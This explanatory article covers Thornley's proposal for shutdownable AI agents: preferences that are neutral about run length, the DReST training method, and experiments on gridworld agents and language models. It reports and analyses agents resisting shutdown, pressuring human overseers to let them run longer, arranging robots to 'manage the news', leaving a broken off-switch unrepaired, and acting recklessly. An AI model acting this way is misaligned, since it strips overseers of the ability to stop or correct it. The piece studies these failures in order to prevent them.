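| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because allowing gives one more paperclip in a run of either length.

This kind of reasoning can go wrong. Suppose a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether you come back to a smashed windshield or an intact one, you would rather not have paid. But paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely. Thornley answers that you should pay because you prefer an intact windshield to a smashed one, even after losing $10. An agent that satisfies POST does not prefer a long run to a short one.

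### What a neutral agent works towards

Neutrality alone doesn't tell an agent how to invest. Suppose an agent can earn $1 now or $3 at the next step, with a 1% chance of shutdown in between. The $1 is better if the run lasts one step and the $3 is better if it lasts two, so neutrality doesn't determine which to choose.

Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, *Neutrality+*. Under this condition, the agent works out the expected utility of each option in runs of each length, adds these up, and chooses the option with the highest total. It ignores how likely each option makes each length. The derivation assumes that the agent's preferences among lotteries of the same length satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, that its preferences are transitive, and that the agent is indifferent to replacing part of a lottery with something equally good.

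Designers can weight the lengths differently by training the agent to value a dollar in a short run more or less than a dollar in a long one. If two-step runs have weight w and one-step runs have weight 1 − w, the $1 is worth 1 and the $3 is worth 3w. The agent invests if w is above 1/3.

These weights work like a survival function. A reward at the first step counts in runs of both lengths, while a reward at the second counts only in the longer one. If a run of n steps has weight (1 − γ)γⁿ⁻¹, and the reward at each step doesn't depend on when the run ends, the agent weights successive rewards by 1, γ, γ² and so on, exactly as an ordinary discounting agent does. But if the agent can change its risk of shutdown, the two differ. An ordinary agent that expects shutdown would recalculate its survival probabilities, while a neutral agent keeps the same weights. The neutral agent acts as if its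 actions couldn't affect the risk, and discounting is equivalent to a chance of ending only if they can't.

The agent doesn't have to believe this, and it can know that it could disable its off-switch. It can also take care to avoid accidents, because Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal. A robot wrecked by a car still counts as running until the signal arrives, so two runs can have the same length even if the robot is wrecked in only one of them. This gives a neutral robot a reason to wait for traffic.

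### The training method

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train for POST called *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories*, or DReST. It uses the ordinary discount γ within a run and a second discount that lowers the reward for repeatedly choosing the same trajectory length. The second discount is written μ here because λ already stands for the hazard rate.

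1. The agent plays a series of runs, for example 64, in the same environment. In each run it can choose between lengths, for instance by pressing a button that delays shutdown. It can't see or remember what it did in earlier runs.
2. When it collects a coin of value c, the program divides c by m, the largest γ-discounted total that the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose.
3. The program counts the earlier runs in the series in which the agent chose this length (a), and the number there would have been if it had divided those runs equally among the available lengths (e).
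4. The reward for the coin is μ^(a − e) × c/m, where μ is between 0 and 1.
5. The learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over the series.

Suppose the best coin in a short run is worth 2 and takes 4 steps to reach, and the best coin in a long run is worth 3 and takes 8. At γ = 0.95, their discounted values at the start are 1.63 and 1.99, so an ordinary agent would always choose the long run. DReST divides the discounted value by m, which is 1.63 for the short run and 1.99 for the long one, so the best performance in either earns 1 before μ applies. If the agent wastes two steps on the way to the coin in the long run, it earns 0.90. The agent therefore still earns more by hurrying, but discounting no longer favors either length.

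Now let μ be 0.9. The first run earns 1 whichever length the agent chooses. In the second run, e is ½. Repeating the first length earns 0.9^½, or 0.95, and switching earns 0.9^(−½), or 1.05. The agent would like to alternate, but it can't remember its last choice. All it can do is choose at random. Here is what it would expect to earn over 64 runs if it always collected the best coin:

| Chance of choosing the long run | Expected total |
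|---|---|
| 100% | 18.8 |
| 95% | 40.2 |
| 80% | 65.1 |
| 50% | 66.9 |

Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy with the highest expected total reward chooses each available run length equally often and collects as much as possible in each. But an agent that chooses the longer run 80% of the time still gets 97% of the maximum, so training pushes it only weakly toward an even split.

Designers may not know m in practice, so Thornley and colleagues also trained agents without dividing by it. In their gridworld, one length offered a coin worth 1 and the other offered a coin worth between 0.01 and 100. With μ = 0.9, the agents still chose fairly randomly between the lengths as long as the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. A lower μ would widen that range.

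### Experiments

The researchers measure the agent's neutrality and usefulness. *Neutrality* is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, in bits. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, 0.47 if it chooses one 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. *Usefulness* is the share of the discounted coin value available at the chosen length that the agent collects.

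Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents that store a separate policy for every situation. In their main gridworld, a run lasted 4 steps, or 8 if the agent pressed a button. Agents with an ordinary reward nearly always pressed it and collected the coin worth 3. DReST agents pressed it about half the time, collecting the coin worth 3 when they did and the coin worth 2 otherwise. They learned about as quickly as the ordinary agents.

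These agents could have memorized the one small grid they were trained on. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 gridworlds, then tested them on 200 with unfamiliar layouts. They also trained a language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written versions of the problem and tested it on 1,000 others with larger coin values.

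| Agent and test | Reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, one gridworld | Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| | DReST | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| PPO, new gridworlds | Ordinary | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| | DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, new gridworlds | Ordinary | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| | DReST | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, new prompts | Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| | DReST | 1.00 | 0.97 |

DReST agents were more useful than ordinary agents in the new gridworlds, although ordinary agents did better in the training gridworlds. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from overfitting.

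As Thorstad notes, usefulness scores are relative to the length of the run, so agents with the same score can collect different amounts. Suppose a coin is worth 2 in a short run and another is worth 4 in a long run. A neutral agent that chooses each length half the time collects 3 on average and an ordinary agent collects 4, but both have a usefulness of 1. Thornley expects a neutral agent to lose less than this in the real world, where it would choose between lotteries and wouldn't have to choose a length at random.

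An agent that scores well on neutrality may also still give something up to delay shutdown. Cullen and colleagues tested their language model on 100 prompts in which it could influence a human overseer to let it run longer. The model with ordinary training did so 91% of the time, and the DReST model did so 47% of the time. A neutral agent should never do it, and 47% is close to the 50% expected from a coin flip, so the DReST model may just have become more random.

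Thornley, Cullen and colleagues ran a better test in a later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2026. They trained two larger models on 2,048 prompts where each choice led to a run of a definite length, then tested them on 500 prompts where the choice only changed the odds of each length. Influencing shutdown always raised the expected score but lowered the score in runs of each length, as in the paperclip example.

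| Model | Average chance of influencing shutdown, before and after DReST | Prompts where influencing was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62%, 30% | 59%, 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42%, 23% | 53%, 0% |

More randomness can't explain these results, because it would have moved the averages towards 50%. They are the best evidence so far that training on POST also produces neutrality. But a 30% chance is still far above zero. Llama also tended to avoid influencing shutdown in a control test where doing so improved the score in runs of every length, so it may have learned to avoid that kind of option rather than to be neutral. All these tests used multiple-choice questions, which are much simpler than the work agents now do.

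### Compensation and lower discount factors

An older proposal, *utility indifference*, dates to Stuart Armstrong's work in 2010. It gives the agent a reward on shutdown equal to the value it would lose, so the agent has no reason to cause or prevent the shutdown, however patient it is.

But an agent fully compensated for the risk of shutdown acts as if shutdown were impossible. Suppose it can spend 5 units now on a project that yields 10 units in 20 steps, and the risk of shutdown is 5% per step. The agent has a 36% chance of lasting long enough to finish, so leaving aside pure time preference, the project is worth only 3.6 units to its users, less than the 5 spent. The compensated agent counts the full 10 and goes ahead. Soares and colleagues pointed out that, for the same reason, it has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down. Thornley adds that these proposals specify a utility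 function but give no method for training an agent to have it.

Lowering γ is much simpler than making the agent neutral. In the paperclip example, an ordinary agent allows shutdown if γ is below 0.625. But this threshold falls as the later reward grows. If the second step yields 20 paperclips instead of 2, γ has to be below 0.0625, and an agent that impatient is useless for most work. The neutral agent allows shutdown in both cases, whatever its γ.

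A lower γ also makes the agent favor shorter runs. *ProCredit* (2026), a method for training agents that work over many turns, calls this a "length tax". An extra turn that changes nothing still delays every later reward, so two equally successful runs get different credit if one is longer. In the experiments, discounting shortened runs on both easy and hard tasks. DReST avoids this preference between lengths by dividing the reward by m, which is also discounted.

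A stricter version is a timer, which makes rewards count fully until a deadline and not at all afterwards. Thornley and colleagues doubt that any deadline is both long enough for useful work and short enough to be safe.

### Would the preferences last?

An agent with preferential gaps might trade itself into a worse position. Suppose it has 4 facts in a short run. It has no preference between that and 2 facts in a long run, so it may swap. It also has no preference between 2 facts in a long run and 3 facts in a short run, so it may swap again and end up with one fact fewer than it started with. Critics argue that a capable agent would fill in its missing preferences to avoid such losses.

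The agent can avoid this loss by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down, although this requires it to remember what it turned down. Thornley also points out that a deployed agent always chooses between lotteries that cover the same lengths, and Neutrality+ ranks all of those. The gaps in the agent's preferences therefore matter in training but never affect its choices after deployment.

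However, Neutrality+ violates another standard axiom, Independence, which says that mixing the same extra possibility into two lotteries shouldn't change which is better. As a result, a neutral agent may want to "manage the news". Suppose it already has 2 units and will soon learn whether staying on for another step would earn it 0 or 3, with equal odds. If the news is bad, the agent will certainly run for the extra step. If the news is good, it has only a 20% chance of doing so, but building a robot now would raise that chance to 80%. Good news would then be more common among the longer runs, raising their average value from 2.5 to 3.3, while the value of a shorter run would stay at 2. So the agent builds the robot, even though it would not resist shutdown itself once it heard the news.

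Thornley replies that the agent can do this only if it can bind itself or another agent in advance, and that doing so uses resources. The first point seems weak for software, since an agent that can write and schedule a program can easily arrange for something to happen later. The second point is more convincing, but it makes the safeguard depend on how much the agent stands to gain.

### Would a capable agent stay neutral?

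Neutrality prevents an agent from resisting shutdown only if resisting would make the outcome worse in runs of some length and would not make it better in runs of any length. Thornley discusses cases where this condition fails. An agent might build a factory on top of its off-switch because that is the best site. Operators can deal with such accidents by having several ways to shut the agent down.

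The case is harder if the agent treats its own survival as evidence of its power. Suppose it thinks that resisting and staying on would show it could make 10 paperclips at the second step, not 2. Allowing shutdown is then worth 1 in a short run and 3 in a long one, while resisting is worth 0 and 10. If both run lengths get equal weight, Neutrality+ requires it to resist. Thornley argues that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put almost no effort into resisting and would almost certainly fail. The argument works if the agent's chance of success depends on its effort, but some off-switches may take very little effort to disable.

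A capable neutral agent could also create agents that aren't neutral about shutdown. Its exact copies would be neutral, but it could train a different kind of agent. Thornley expects that this would be difficult for the agent and easy for people to notice.

An agent that stays neutral about shutdown can still be reckless. Suppose it can earn $1 by working, with a 1% chance of shutdown afterwards, or $2 by stealing, with a 99% chance. If it keeps running, it earns another $100 either way. The expected total is $100 for working and $3 for stealing, but the neutral agent steals because it gets an extra dollar whether or not it is shut down. The threat of shutdown, which can deter a patient agent, doesn't deter this one. Thornley answers that operators can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing, as many times as necessary. That is reasonable for theft, but it doesn't help if the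 first reckless act does irreversible harm.

Finally, training may fail to make an agent neutral in new situations, just as it may fail with any other goal. Thornley hopes POST is easier to teach than human values because it is simple and a program can easily measure how long a run lasted.

### Who looks after the off-switch?

A neutral agent won't give up reward to disable its off-switch or to repair a broken one. Suppose the switch breaks, and repairing it would make early shutdown more likely and reduce the agent's reward by 1 unit in runs of every length. The agent would then leave the switch broken.

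The agent still has a reason to prepare for shutdown. If saving its work takes 1 unit of value and preserves 5 units in a short run, the agent gains 4 units in short runs and loses 1 in long ones. If it weights short and long runs equally, it saves its work. An agent under utility indifference would not, because it acts as if the short run could never happen.

Designers could also reward the agent for maintaining the switch. If it got 2 units for a working switch, whatever the length of the run, it would spend the 1 unit on the repair. This is compatible with POST, which allows almost any preference between runs of the same length. But the reward would have to depend on whether the switch really works, so operators would still need to test it themselves.
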